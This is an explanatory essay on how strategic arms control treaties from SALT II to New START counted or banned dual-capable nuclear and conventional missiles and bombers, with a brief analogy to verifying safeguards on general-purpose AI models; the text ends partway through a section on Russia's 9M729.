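# Nuclear and conventional versions of the same weapon in arms control treaties, and what they suggest for general-purpose AI

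## Delivery systems, warheads and what strategic treaties counted

Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed a series of treaties to limit their nuclear forces. These treaties mostly limited delivery systems, the missiles and aircraft that carry a weapon to its target, rather than the nuclear weapons themselves. Many delivery systems are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon. Negotiators therefore repeatedly had to decide how to treat conventional missiles and bombers that looked like nuclear ones.

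The nuclear and conventional versions of the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines, were nearly identical in appearance, according to Thomas (1989), *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs*. Every version was 5.56 meters long and 53 centimeters in diameter. The nuclear warhead was smaller, which left room for an extra fuel tank, so the nuclear missile could fly about 2,500 kilometers and the conventional land-attack missile about 1,300. (A later U.S. Navy fact file gives 1,600 for a newer conventional model.) The conventional missile had a second guidance system that compared the ground near the target with stored images, because a 1,000-pound-class explosive has to land much closer to its target than a nuclear one does. An admiral quoted by Thomas said that converting one version to the other would have required replacing the front third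 of the missile at a depot on shore.

The Navy planned to buy about 4,000 Tomahawks, 758 of them nuclear, and to spread them over some 200 vessels. A Soviet analyst who counted every Tomahawk as nuclear would have overstated the number of nuclear ones about fivefold, but accepting the American labels would have left more than 3,200 missiles unchecked.

### Why treaties counted delivery systems

Missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in shipyards are large enough to see in satellite photographs. Thomas notes that a state can verify a limit on submarine-launched ballistic missiles with high confidence by counting the launch tubes on each submarine during construction, using satellites that it would have paid for anyway. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) groups such satellites with radars and electronic surveillance as "national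 technical means", the treaties' term for a state's own monitoring tools, operated from outside the other side's territory. The agreements of the 1970s relied on them almost entirely, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them. Extensive inspection on American and Soviet soil began only with the INF Treaty of 1987.

Satellites reveal very little about nuclear weapons. The weapons are small and easy to move, and governments guard their designs. A plutonium warhead gives off neutrons, but Thomas reports estimates that a portable detector needs a few minutes to pick them up from about ten meters away. By the same estimates, 20 centimeters of lithium hydride would prevent a detector one meter away from finding the warhead in one minute. She concludes that a government could hide warheads inside ships, rooms or even large boxes.

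The Moscow Treaty of 2002, the one treaty that tried to limit warheads without first agreeing how to count them, shows why the indirect method lasted. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2012. The Congressional Research Service points out that the text contained no agreed definition of what counted, so each side declared its own number and neither could confirm the other's.

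Counting launchers instead of weapons works as long as each launcher holds only one kind of weapon, which was not true of cruise missile launchers. A Tomahawk fits an ordinary torpedo tube, and the vertical launchers on surface ships also held antiaircraft missiles, so the number of launchers gave an upper bound far above the number of nuclear missiles. W. Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to the Soviet Union, warned that such missiles, "by their nature difficult to count because of their small size", would make future agreements impossible (reprinted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1982). He was too pessimistic about agreements in general, as START I and New START later showed, but cruise missiles did give negotiators the most trouble.

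### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from START I, and New START kept much of it. START I's definitions are in an annex, the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers, roughly the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the continental United States and the northwestern edge of Russia. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) needs a range of only 600 kilometers. A heavy bomber either can fly more than 8,000 kilometers without refueling or is equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

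A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, while a cruise missile flies on aerodynamic lift, like an unmanned airplane. Treaties classify cruise missiles by where they are launched: air-launched (ALCM), sea-launched from a ship or submarine (SLCM), or ground-launched (GLCM). A long-range ALCM can fly more than 600 kilometers. These categories partly reflect diplomatic convenience. START I's definition of an ALCM covered only types tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 1986. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which explained the later treaty to the Senate, says that the negotiators chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, which had flown from an aircraft earlier.

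These definitions repeatedly refer to a missile or bomber "of a type, any one of which" has some property. If one bomber of a type is equipped for nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type is classified as a heavy bomber, including those without the equipment. This matters for weapons with nuclear and conventional versions because, by default, the most dangerous example determines how the whole type is classified. A state that wants less strict treatment for its conventional version has to obtain a special rule.

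A counting rule determines which objects count toward a limit, and for how much. An attribution rule is a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of warheads to a missile or bomber, whatever it carries. START I attributed warheads to each type of missile, so a missile carrying fewer than its attributed number still counted in full. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles on each deployed ballistic missile, which are the parts that carry weapons back through the atmosphere. It kept attribution for bombers, counting each as one warhead, even though the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20. Neither the United States nor Russia routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero.

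A "warhead" in these treaties is therefore a counting unit that may not match a nuclear weapon actually loaded, which makes comparisons across treaties unreliable. START I counted each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles as ten warheads, while New START counted each bomber as one. Fifty of these bombers, with the same weapons, would have counted as 500 warheads under START I and 50 under New START.

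Three more terms describe how an item can be excluded from the count. Two versions are distinguishable if national technical means can observe the differences between them or, where the other side finds those observations inconclusive, if inspectors can see the differences on site. The test covers all the functional and external differences together, so no single difference has to be sufficient. Conversion is an agreed physical change that removes a nuclear capability. New START allowed it for launchers and heavy bombers but had no procedure for converting a ballistic missile. In an exhibition, one party shows a weapon to the other. For example, the owner presents the first converted bomber of a type, both sides record its distinguishing features, and inspectors later check other aircraft against that record.

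### What four treaties limited

Most of the cases come from SALT II, the INF Treaty, START I and New START. The START I figures below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), and the New START figures come from the Arms Control Association.

| Treaty | What it limited | Central numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979; never in force) | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 2,400 in total, due to fall to 2,250 |
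| INF Treaty (1987; ended 2019) | Ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero |
| START I (1991; in force 1994–2009) | Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, and the warheads counted for them | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads, at most 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles |
| New START (signed 2010; in force from 2011, expired 5 February 2026) | Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers; their warheads; launchers and such bombers, deployed or not | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers |

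SLCMs are missing from the table. They stayed outside the treaty limits, and the two governments dealt with them by political declaration.

### Legal and political commitments

A treaty is binding under international law. The United States can join one only after the Senate consents, as it did for New START by 71 votes to 26. The text sets out the data and inspections each side may demand of the other, a commission for disputes, and a procedure for leaving, which under New START requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. A politically binding commitment is a government promise that international law does not enforce. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons, including nuclear Tomahawks, from surface ships and attack submarines, and the Soviet Union answered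 with a similar pledge. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles*, written for Congress soon afterward, observed that such reciprocal declarations "carry no legal obligations" and give neither side an explicit right to monitor the other. Each side can still use its own satellites and other intelligence, but these are not much help in monitoring cruise missiles.

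It is harder to say how much the legal form adds in practice. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, even though that was a formal treaty. The nuclear Tomahawk went into storage ashore under a mere declaration and never returned to sea, and the Obama administration eventually retired it, as the New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II* recounts. Declarations can also mean less than they seem to. The Soviet Union stated alongside START I that an American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty on missile defense would be grounds for leaving START, but when the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia stayed in START. A treaty does reliably add the right to inspect, for as long as both sides honor it.

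### Five ways to treat a weapon with two versions

Suppose a delivery system comes in a nuclear and a conventional version. Negotiators have at least five options:

1. They can count both versions toward the limit, as New START did with conventional warheads on deployed ballistic missiles.
2. They can ban both, as the INF Treaty did with ground-launched missiles in its range band.
3. They can exempt a conventional version that the other side can tell apart, which was START I's approach to long-range ALCMs.
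4. They can count everything at first and remove an item once its owner has converted it, the route New START offered for bombers.
5. They can leave the weapon out of the treaty and rely on a political promise, such as the declarations beside START I that capped each side's long-range nuclear SLCMs at 880.

An invented country has 100 identical missiles, 80 nuclear and 20 conventional, and is bound by a treaty that counts missiles. The last column of the table shows what happens if the country secretly puts nuclear warheads on the 20 conventional missiles.

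| Treatment | Missiles in the treaty's count | Nuclear missiles outside the count after secret rearming |
|---|---|---|
| Count both | 100 | 0 |
| Ban both | 0 allowed; the owner destroys all 100 | None, unless the owner hid missiles |
| Exempt a distinguishable version | 100 while the missiles look identical; 80 once the conventional ones differ visibly | 20 |
| Remove converted items | 100 before conversion; 80 after | 20, if the owner can reverse the conversion |
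| Political promise | None; the owner declares 80 nuclear missiles | 20 beyond the declared number, with no right to inspect |

Counting both versions is safer for the other side but restricts the owner. Under a ceiling of 80 missiles, a country that wants to keep its 20 conventional missiles can have only 60 nuclear ones. An attribution rule of three warheads per missile would also add 60 warheads that do not exist to the country's total. If conventional missiles are exempt, the owner can keep 80 nuclear and 20 conventional missiles under the same ceiling, but the other side has to worry about whether the 20 are really conventional.

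The exemption also gives this country nothing at first, because its missiles are identical and it has to make the two kinds visibly different before it can claim an exemption. Conversion requires more than a change in appearance, because it has to remove the missile's ability to carry a nuclear weapon. Its value depends on how long reversal would take and whether inspectors would notice. A ban is the easiest of the five to police at a known base, where a single missile of the forbidden type proves a violation. But it does nothing about missiles in a secret warehouse, and the owner has to give up 20 conventional weapons that may not have threatened anyone's nuclear balance.

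General-purpose AI models raise a similar problem in a less tangible form. They can do many kinds of task, including some that could cause serious harm. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can copy them as a file. Its safeguards are the training, filters and access rules that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. A model with safeguards and a model without them may share most or all of their weights, much as the two Tomahawks shared an airframe. Could states that wanted an agreement on such models count both versions, ban both, exempt the one with safeguards, accept some form of conversion, or settle for a promise? What would an inspector need to see in each case?

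## Bombers and air-launched cruise missiles in SALT II and START I

SALT II and START I treated conventional cruise missiles on bombers differently. Under SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, a bomber with long-range cruise missiles fell under a special limit whether the missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Under START I, twelve years later, a conventional missile was exempt from the nuclear rules if its owner could show the other side how it differed from a nuclear one. In both treaties the numerical limits applied mostly to bombers rather than missiles, so negotiators also had to distinguish bombers that carried cruise missiles from others of the same type.

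### What SALT II counted

Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled the main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. Besides the overall total of 2,400, they agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 for systems with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, which let one missile attack several separate targets), according to a history in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. In the final treaty, reprinted in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, bombers equipped for cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers also counted toward the 1,320, of which at most 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles. A country that used all 1,200 therefore had room for 120 cruise-missile bombers and had to give up one MIRVed missile for each additional bomber. These bombers could carry an average of 28 cruise missiles each,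 so 120 of them could have carried 3,360.

By the treaty's wording, a bomber counted under this ceiling even if its cruise missiles were conventional. The definition covers cruise missiles that are "weapon-delivery vehicles" and that a party has tested from or deployed on aircraft, and it does not mention the type of warhead. The agreed statements, printed with the articles in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), instead distinguished armed vehicles from unarmed ones. An unarmed pilotless aircraft was not a cruise missile if it looked different from one on the outside, and neither side could convert long-range cruise missiles into such drones or drones into missiles.

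Robert O'Neill, introducing a monograph by Huisken on cruise missiles in SALT II, explained that a finer distinction was hard to draw because an outsider could not reliably determine a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by inspecting it, watching its test flights or noting what carried it. The parties dealt with range by classifying missiles by type. If one missile of a type could fly more than 600 kilometers, all of them counted as long-range unless the shorter-range ones looked different. They did not attempt a similar rule for warheads.

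### Functionally related observable differences

The United States would have had difficulty staying within the ceiling of 1,320 if putting one cruise missile on one bomber had made every similar bomber count. The two governments' agreed data for November 1978, also kept by the Federation of American Scientists, list 1,046 American launchers for MIRVed missiles and 574 heavy bombers, none of them equipped for long-range cruise missiles. If all 574 bombers had counted as cruise-missile carriers, the total would have been 1,620, 300 over the ceiling.

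By default, SALT II treated every bomber of a type the same. An aircraft could be treated differently if it had "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. The other side had to be able to verify these features by national technical means, if necessary with some cooperation from the owner. An aircraft built like a heavy bomber did not count as one if its features showed that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The same test determined whether a bomber counted as a cruise-missile carrier.

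The difference had to relate to function because a visible difference alone proves very little. A painted stripe is easy to add and has no effect on what a bomber can carry. Removing the bomb bay does change what the bomber can carry, and the change is visible to satellites and takes work to reverse. The Soviet Union promised that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it would make functional changes of this kind to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers.

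The strict test did not apply to the heavy bombers that the parties already had, the B-52, B-1, Tu-95 and Myasishchev. For these, any "externally observable" difference was enough to separate cruise-missile carriers from the rest, even if it did not relate to function. The exception covered the case that mattered most in 1979, a fleet of B-52s of which only some would carry the new missile. An ordinary B-52 would probably have failed the strict test anyway, since a workshop could equip it for cruise missiles. The weaker test was also less risky than it sounds, because every B-52 counted toward the overall total of launchers and bombers, so a deception would have affected only the limit of 1,320.

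Two more rules supported the visual test. A converted bomber came under the limit as soon as it left the workshop. Neither side could test long-range cruise missiles from aircraft other than bombers, which kept transport planes from becoming missile carriers. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honored its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### START I's exemption for conventional missiles

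START I kept the 600-kilometer threshold but divided the missiles above it by warhead. A long-range nuclear ALCM was one that was nuclear-armed, and a long-range non-nuclear ALCM was one that was not. These definitions could not settle much alone, since an observer cannot see the warhead. The rule that did the work is in Article III of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, and it depended on a date:

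- If any missile of a type first flew from a heavy bomber on or before December 31, 1988, every long-range missile of that type counted as nuclear.
- If the first such flight came later, a missile was exempt provided that it was non-nuclear and distinguishable from nuclear ALCMs.
- A conventional missile of a later type that inspectors could not tell apart from a nuclear one counted as nuclear.

The burden of proof was on the missile's owner, which had to notify the other side of the features that distinguished its conventional missile from nuclear ones and then demonstrate them at an exhibition. The Soviet Union did not have to prove, or even suspect, that an American missile was nuclear. A government that wanted the exemption had to plan for it when it designed the missile.

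The nuclear and conventional versions of the American AGM-86 cruise missile shared an airframe. The AGM-86B was a nuclear missile for the B-52, and START I listed it by name as an existing nuclear type. Beginning in 1986, the US Air Force converted some AGM-86Bs into a conventional missile, the AGM-86C, by replacing the nuclear warhead with high explosive and adding satellite navigation. B-52s fired the converted missiles at Iraq in January 1991, half a year before the American and Soviet presidents signed START I.

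Under the wording of Article III, an AGM-86C of the same type as the AGM-86B counted as nuclear. No distinguishing feature could have changed that, because only types that first flew after 1988 could be exempt. This seems sensible, since the Air Force had shown that it could replace the nuclear warhead with a conventional one, and a Soviet planner had no reason to assume that it could not do the reverse.

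The classification had little practical effect on the United States. START I had no overall ceiling on the number of ALCMs, and a B-52 equipped for nuclear ALCMs counted the same whether it carried nuclear or conventional missiles. The classification would have been a problem only if the United States had wanted to put the AGM-86C on bombers that it declared unable to carry long-range nuclear missiles.

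### The categories of heavy bomber

START I sorted heavy bombers by the weapons they were equipped for, and the categories had very different consequences for the count.

| Aircraft | Counted toward the 1,600 missiles and bombers | Warheads attributed | Separate cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs | Yes | 10 each for the first 150 American bombers, 8 each for the first 180 Soviet ones | None |
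| Equipped only for other nuclear weapons (bombs and shorter-range missiles) | Yes | 1 each | None |
| Equipped only for non-nuclear weapons | No | 0 | 75, shared with the next row |
| Training bombers, and former bombers now used as tankers or for reconnaissance or jamming | No | 0 | 75, shared with the row above |
| Test bombers | No | 0 | 20 |

If one bomber was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, all bombers of its type again counted as equipped for them, except those that lacked the equipment and could be distinguished from those that had it. A bomber outside this category still counted as equipped for other nuclear weapons, with one warhead, until its owner had qualified it for one of the exempt groups.

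Qualifying as a conventional bomber was difficult. The bomber had to be "non-modern", which the U.S. State Department's published definitions explain as meaning that the first aircraft of its type had arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier, so a government could not build a new bomber and immediately declare it conventional. The aircraft had to meet the treaty's requirements for conversion, and the owner could never turn it back into a nuclear bomber. It could not share a base with nuclear bombers, and nuclear weapons for bombers had to be stored at least 100 kilometers from its base. At the start of the treaty, the owner had to exhibit every conventional bomber.

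The timing rules were also asymmetric. A bomber newly equipped with long-range nuclear missiles counted as carrying them as soon as it left the workshop, but one converted to a role that counted for less kept its old status until the other side had finished inspecting it or had let 20 days pass without an inspection.

The cap of 75 limited the damage if all of this failed. If the United States had filled the allowance with conventional bombers and secretly equipped each one for 20 nuclear cruise missiles, the most that START I allowed on an American bomber, it would have gained 1,500 missiles outside the count. That equals a quarter of the 6,000 warheads that the treaty permitted. Any trainers or tankers in the allowance would have reduced the number of extra missiles.

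Some aircraft did not fit the categories, so the negotiators dealt with them by name. According to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the Soviet Tu-142 patrol aircraft had essentially the same design as the Tu-95 heavy bomber. The parties still agreed not to count it toward the limit of 75, much as they had agreed in SALT II to call it a different type. Training versions of the Tu-95 did count toward the limit, as did all the old Myasishchev bombers except three that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo for its space shuttle.

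### How the bomber count worked

Under START I, 100 American bombers, each equipped for 20 long-range nuclear ALCMs, counted as 100 delivery systems and, at 10 warheads per bomber, as 1,000 warheads. They could carry 2,000 missiles, so half of the missiles legally went uncounted. The treaty discounted Soviet bombers by the same proportion. A hundred of them, each equipped for the permitted maximum of 16 missiles, counted as 800 warheads and could carry 1,600.

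The discount applied only to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. Each additional bomber counted for the largest number of missiles that any bomber of the same type and variant was equipped to carry. For example, 160 American bombers equipped to carry 20 missiles each would have counted as 150 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 1,700 warheads, although they could carry 3,200 missiles. A bomber equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. New START later applied this rule to all nuclear bombers.

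Attribution is a poor measure of how many weapons a bomber can deliver, but it made the conventional version easier to handle because inspectors did not have to find out what a B-52 was carrying on a particular day. The owner could also use a counted bomber in a conventional war. The treaty's agreed statements allowed each side to station heavy bombers abroad temporarily, for example for conventional operations against a third country. A side had to inform the other if any of its bombers stayed abroad longer than 30 days or if more than 30 were abroad at once.

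### Could a conventional test hide a nuclear role?

The Soviet negotiators worried less about conventional cruise missiles themselves than about the United States testing them from bombers that did not count as nuclear cruise-missile carriers. The United States might learn from such tests most of what it needed to know to use nuclear cruise missiles from those bombers. Each bomber would still count as carrying only one warhead, and the Soviet Union would see only conventional tests.

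This concern led to an argument about the words "not equipped". Soviet negotiators interpreted them to mean that an aircraft *could not be* equipped for the weapon, which is close to the functional test in SALT II. The parties agreed to reject that interpretation, so under START I distinguishing features had to confirm only that the aircraft was not currently equipped. Each side chose the features for its own bombers. After Soviet negotiators complained that the American choices would be inadequate, the United States said in July 1991 that it had a responsibility to pick "meaningful" ones. A dissatisfied party could take the matter to the treaty's compliance commission.

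#### Universal attachment joints

The US government's account, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, explains why the two sides disagreed about the joints that hold weapons under a bomber's wings and fuselage. The Soviet Union said that the joints for nuclear cruise missiles on its bombers had no other use, so their presence was good evidence of a bomber's role. Some American joints were "universal", meaning that they held several kinds of weapon, so they did not show which kind a bomber was equipped for.

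The two sides listed the dimensions of the joints in the treaty's database, and each then issued a statement about what the list meant. The United States said the data helped only to establish how many missiles a known carrier could hold. It said the data could not be used to distinguish American carriers from other American bombers, and that having such joints did not make another kind of airplane a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union largely accepted this in its reply but kept the joints as a distinguishing feature that a bomber's owner could choose to use.

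#### The B-2

The B-2 was a new American bomber that had never launched a long-range nuclear ALCM. START I counted a bomber as equipped for such missiles only if a bomber of its type had flight-tested one, so the B-2 did not count as equipped for them. It was also exempt from exhibition and inspection until such a test took place. The Soviet Union feared that the United States would use tests of long-range conventional missiles to prepare the B-2 for nuclear ones while the bomber remained closed to inspectors.

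The United States answered on July 29, 1991 with a politically binding statement whose text it had negotiated with the Soviet side. It said it had no plans to equip deployed B-2s for long-range nuclear ALCMs until it had flight-tested one from a B-2. After such a test, the ordinary rules would apply. A future Soviet bomber that had not been used in such a test would be treated the same way as the B-2. Only the first assurance added anything on the Soviet concern, since the treaty already contained the rule about what would happen after a test. That promise closed a gap in a case where Soviet inspectors had no right to look at the airplane.

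#### The TSSAM

The same argument came up again over an actual missile, the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM). In June 1991, after press reports about the missile, the American delegation gave the Soviets a copy of the Air Force's press release as a courtesy. The Soviets responded that they were concerned about conventional tests and pointed out that the TSSAM would use universal joints, which both the B-52 and the B-2 had. They argued that if the United States tested the missile from the B-2, the B-2 might then carry long-range nuclear ALCMs.

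The United States replied that the TSSAM was a short-range, non-nuclear missile with no connection to START. It said that using the missile on the B-2 would not mean the bomber was equipped for long-range nuclear missiles and would not change its status. The two chief negotiators discussed this reply on July 27. The United States also repeated its assurance about the B-2.

The American reply was legally strong, because a short-range missile was not a long-range ALCM of either kind. It did not really address the physical argument, which concerned the joint rather than the missile attached to it. But if a conventional missile on a universal joint was enough to make a bomber a nuclear cruise-missile carrier, as the Soviet position implied, the United States could hardly have put conventional missiles on any bomber without having it counted as one. The exemption in Article III would then have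 been of very little use to the United States.

### The Backfire

The dispute over the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which Americans called the Backfire, was about its range and mission. Both sides knew what the aircraft was, but they disagreed about whether it could attack the United States and therefore whether it belonged in a treaty on intercontinental weapons.

The issue had already delayed SALT II. Ford administration officials considered an interim deal, described in records at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, that would have removed the Backfire from the draft treaty and left both it and cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited "for time being". The 1979 treaty named only the Tu-95 and the Myasishchev as Soviet heavy bombers. At the Vienna summit, Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental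 range or increase its production rate.

In the START talks, the United States again sought to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, and the Soviet Union insisted that it was not one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' document, the two sides left it out of the treaty in return for a Soviet declaration on July 31, 1991. The Soviet Union promised to have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, with no transfers between the two allowances. It also promised not to give them an intercontinental capability "in any manner", including by equipping them for in-flight refueling. The declaration was politically binding and was to last as long as START I.

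If 500 Backfires had counted as heavy bombers, they would have used up nearly a third of the Soviet allowance of 1,600 missiles and bombers. The promise about refueling also filled a gap in the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber. START I measured range without refueling, so a Backfire with a refueling probe could have flown much farther and still stayed below the range threshold.

The negotiators wrote a stricter rule for future bombers into the treaty itself. Any undeclared bomber whose planform area (roughly, the area of its outline seen from above) exceeded 310 square meters would count as a heavy bomber, unless its owner could show to the other side's satisfaction that it had neither a heavy bomber's range nor long-range nuclear missiles.

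## The INF Treaty's ban on nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and banned them from building or testing new ones. The treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so inspectors never had to decide whether a missile was nuclear.

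The missiles that led to the treaty were nuclear. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometers, just short of the threshold for an ICBM. NATO decided in 1979 to answer with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs) unless negotiations removed the need for them (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, 2012). The United States had no conventional GLCM in service when it signed the treaty, so the ban on conventional missiles mostly concerned weapons it might want later.

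### What "weapon-delivery vehicle" covered

The treaty text, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, defines a GLCM as a ground-launched cruise missile "that is a weapon-delivery vehicle", and defines a ground-launched ballistic missile the same way. As in SALT II, the phrase covered both conventional and nuclear missiles.

The ban did not cover unarmed vehicles, but a country could not exempt some of its missiles by removing their warheads. Under Article VII, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), once a country had tested or deployed one missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a "weapon-delivery vehicle". Some senators later asked whether the term would also cover weapons not yet invented. In May 1988 the two governments confirmed that it covered any device designed to damage or destroy a target, whether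 it used current or future technology.

The treaty allowed two kinds of rocket that resembled the banned ones. It exempted missiles developed and tested only to intercept objects in the air or in space. It also allowed each side up to 35 launchers for research boosters, provided that the side used the boosters only to test objects other than the boosters themselves.

### Why American officials accepted a ban on both

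Richard Perle, the Pentagon's leading arms control official until 1987, had opposed the ban on conventional GLCMs while in government. In early 1988 he asked the Senate to amend the treaty so the United States could keep them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*, he called the ban "the single most serious defect" in the treaty because it would deprive commanders of an accurate long-range alternative to nuclear weapons. He still supported ratification.

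An administration official replied that allowing conventional GLCMs "would have been a verification nightmare". To prove that a missile was conventional, the owner would have had to let inspectors examine it closely. The official said nobody was "wild about the Soviets peeking into" the construction and wiring of American cruise missiles. Other officials warned that such a large change would reopen the negotiations and might wreck the agreement.

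The Soviet draft treaty of April 1987 already covered every ground-launched missile in the range band, without distinguishing nuclear from conventional ones. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), written for the Senate, describes this draft and explains why American negotiators preferred a complete ban to a low limit. Until July 1987, each side expected to keep enough missiles outside Europe to carry 100 warheads. A country that keeps some missiles has a legitimate reason to keep making and testing them, and an inspector who finds a missile has to work out whether it is permitted. Once Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles, the negotiators could ban production and flight tests as well.

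The same reasoning applies to a conventional exemption. If conventional GLCMs had been legal, the United States could have kept a GLCM factory, trained crews and flown tests, all of which would also have been useful for a nuclear GLCM. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, told senators that a force of hidden missiles would become "useless" without test flights. That argument would have been much weaker if a legal conventional version had been flying every year.

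The ban also spared the United States some unwanted inspections on its own territory. American negotiators had proposed the right to inspect any site where a forbidden missile might be hidden. After the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the missiles entirely, the Americans settled for inspections of declared sites, because their original proposal would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to sensitive American facilities and private property.

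The treaty still had to deal with similar-looking missiles. In October 1987, weeks before the signing, the Soviet Union disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked like that of the SS-25, a legal ICBM made at the same plant in Votkinsk. Because of this resemblance, the two sides agreed that thirty American inspectors could live at the plant, take images of the inside of every missile canister that left it, and open eight canisters a year. Up to six times a year, the United States could also require the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles for satellites to see. Conventional GLCMs would have been harder to check, because a nuclear GLCM could have looked identical from the outside.

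### The same missile on land and at sea

The American GLCM, the BGM-109G, was a Tomahawk on a mobile ground launcher. The Air Force had adapted it from the Navy's missile because NATO wanted a weapon that several countries could host. The treaty required the United States to destroy it but did not restrict the Tomahawks on ships and submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the ban did not apply to missiles launched from the sea or the air.

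American negotiators first wanted the option of converting some of the missiles to other uses instead of destroying them. When Gorbachev agreed in July 1987 to eliminate the missiles entirely, Soviet officials listed conversion as an obstacle, including changes such as turning ground-launched cruise missiles into sea-launched ones. The United States dropped the option within a week. The Navy could still buy new Tomahawks, so the Soviet Union gained little protection from cruise missiles in general, but it did get the ground-launched ones out of Europe and ensured that the Air Force's missiles would not be reused on ships.

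By the end of the elimination period in June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692. The American total included 443 GLCMs. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, the last of which was gone by May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under The INF Treaty* (2019). The parties agreed to destroy cruise missiles by cutting up the airframe and crushing the launch canister. The Soviet Union also destroyed its own new GLCM, the SSC-X-4, before deploying it.

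The INF Treaty left the nuclear warheads intact. Each side removed the nuclear device and guidance equipment before destroying a missile, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both sides could adapt the warheads for systems outside the treaty. Senator Jesse Helms considered this a fatal flaw. The chief American negotiator, Max Kampelman, and senators of both parties rejected his criticism, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senators Call Helms' INF Criticism a 'Red Herring'*. Helms was right about the facts, but verifying the destruction of warheads would have required each side to show the other its weapon designs. The treaty was meant to reduce nuclear forces, yet it banned conventional missiles and let both sides keep their nuclear explosives.

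### Disputes over range, launchers and drones

Because the ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, the later disputes were about other parts of the definition: how far a missile could fly, what had launched it, and whether an armed drone counted as a missile. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, so neither side could settle these disputes by visiting the other's bases.

#### Russia's 9M729

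The United States accused Russia of building a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American officials raised the matter with Congress in 2011 and with Russia in 2013, after concluding that the missile was ground-launched. The State Department declared Russia in violation every year from 2014.

The American case depended on a treaty rule that let a country test a sea-launched missile on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either test might have been legal for a different missile, but together they showed that the same missile could fly a banned distance and be launched from a mobile launcher.

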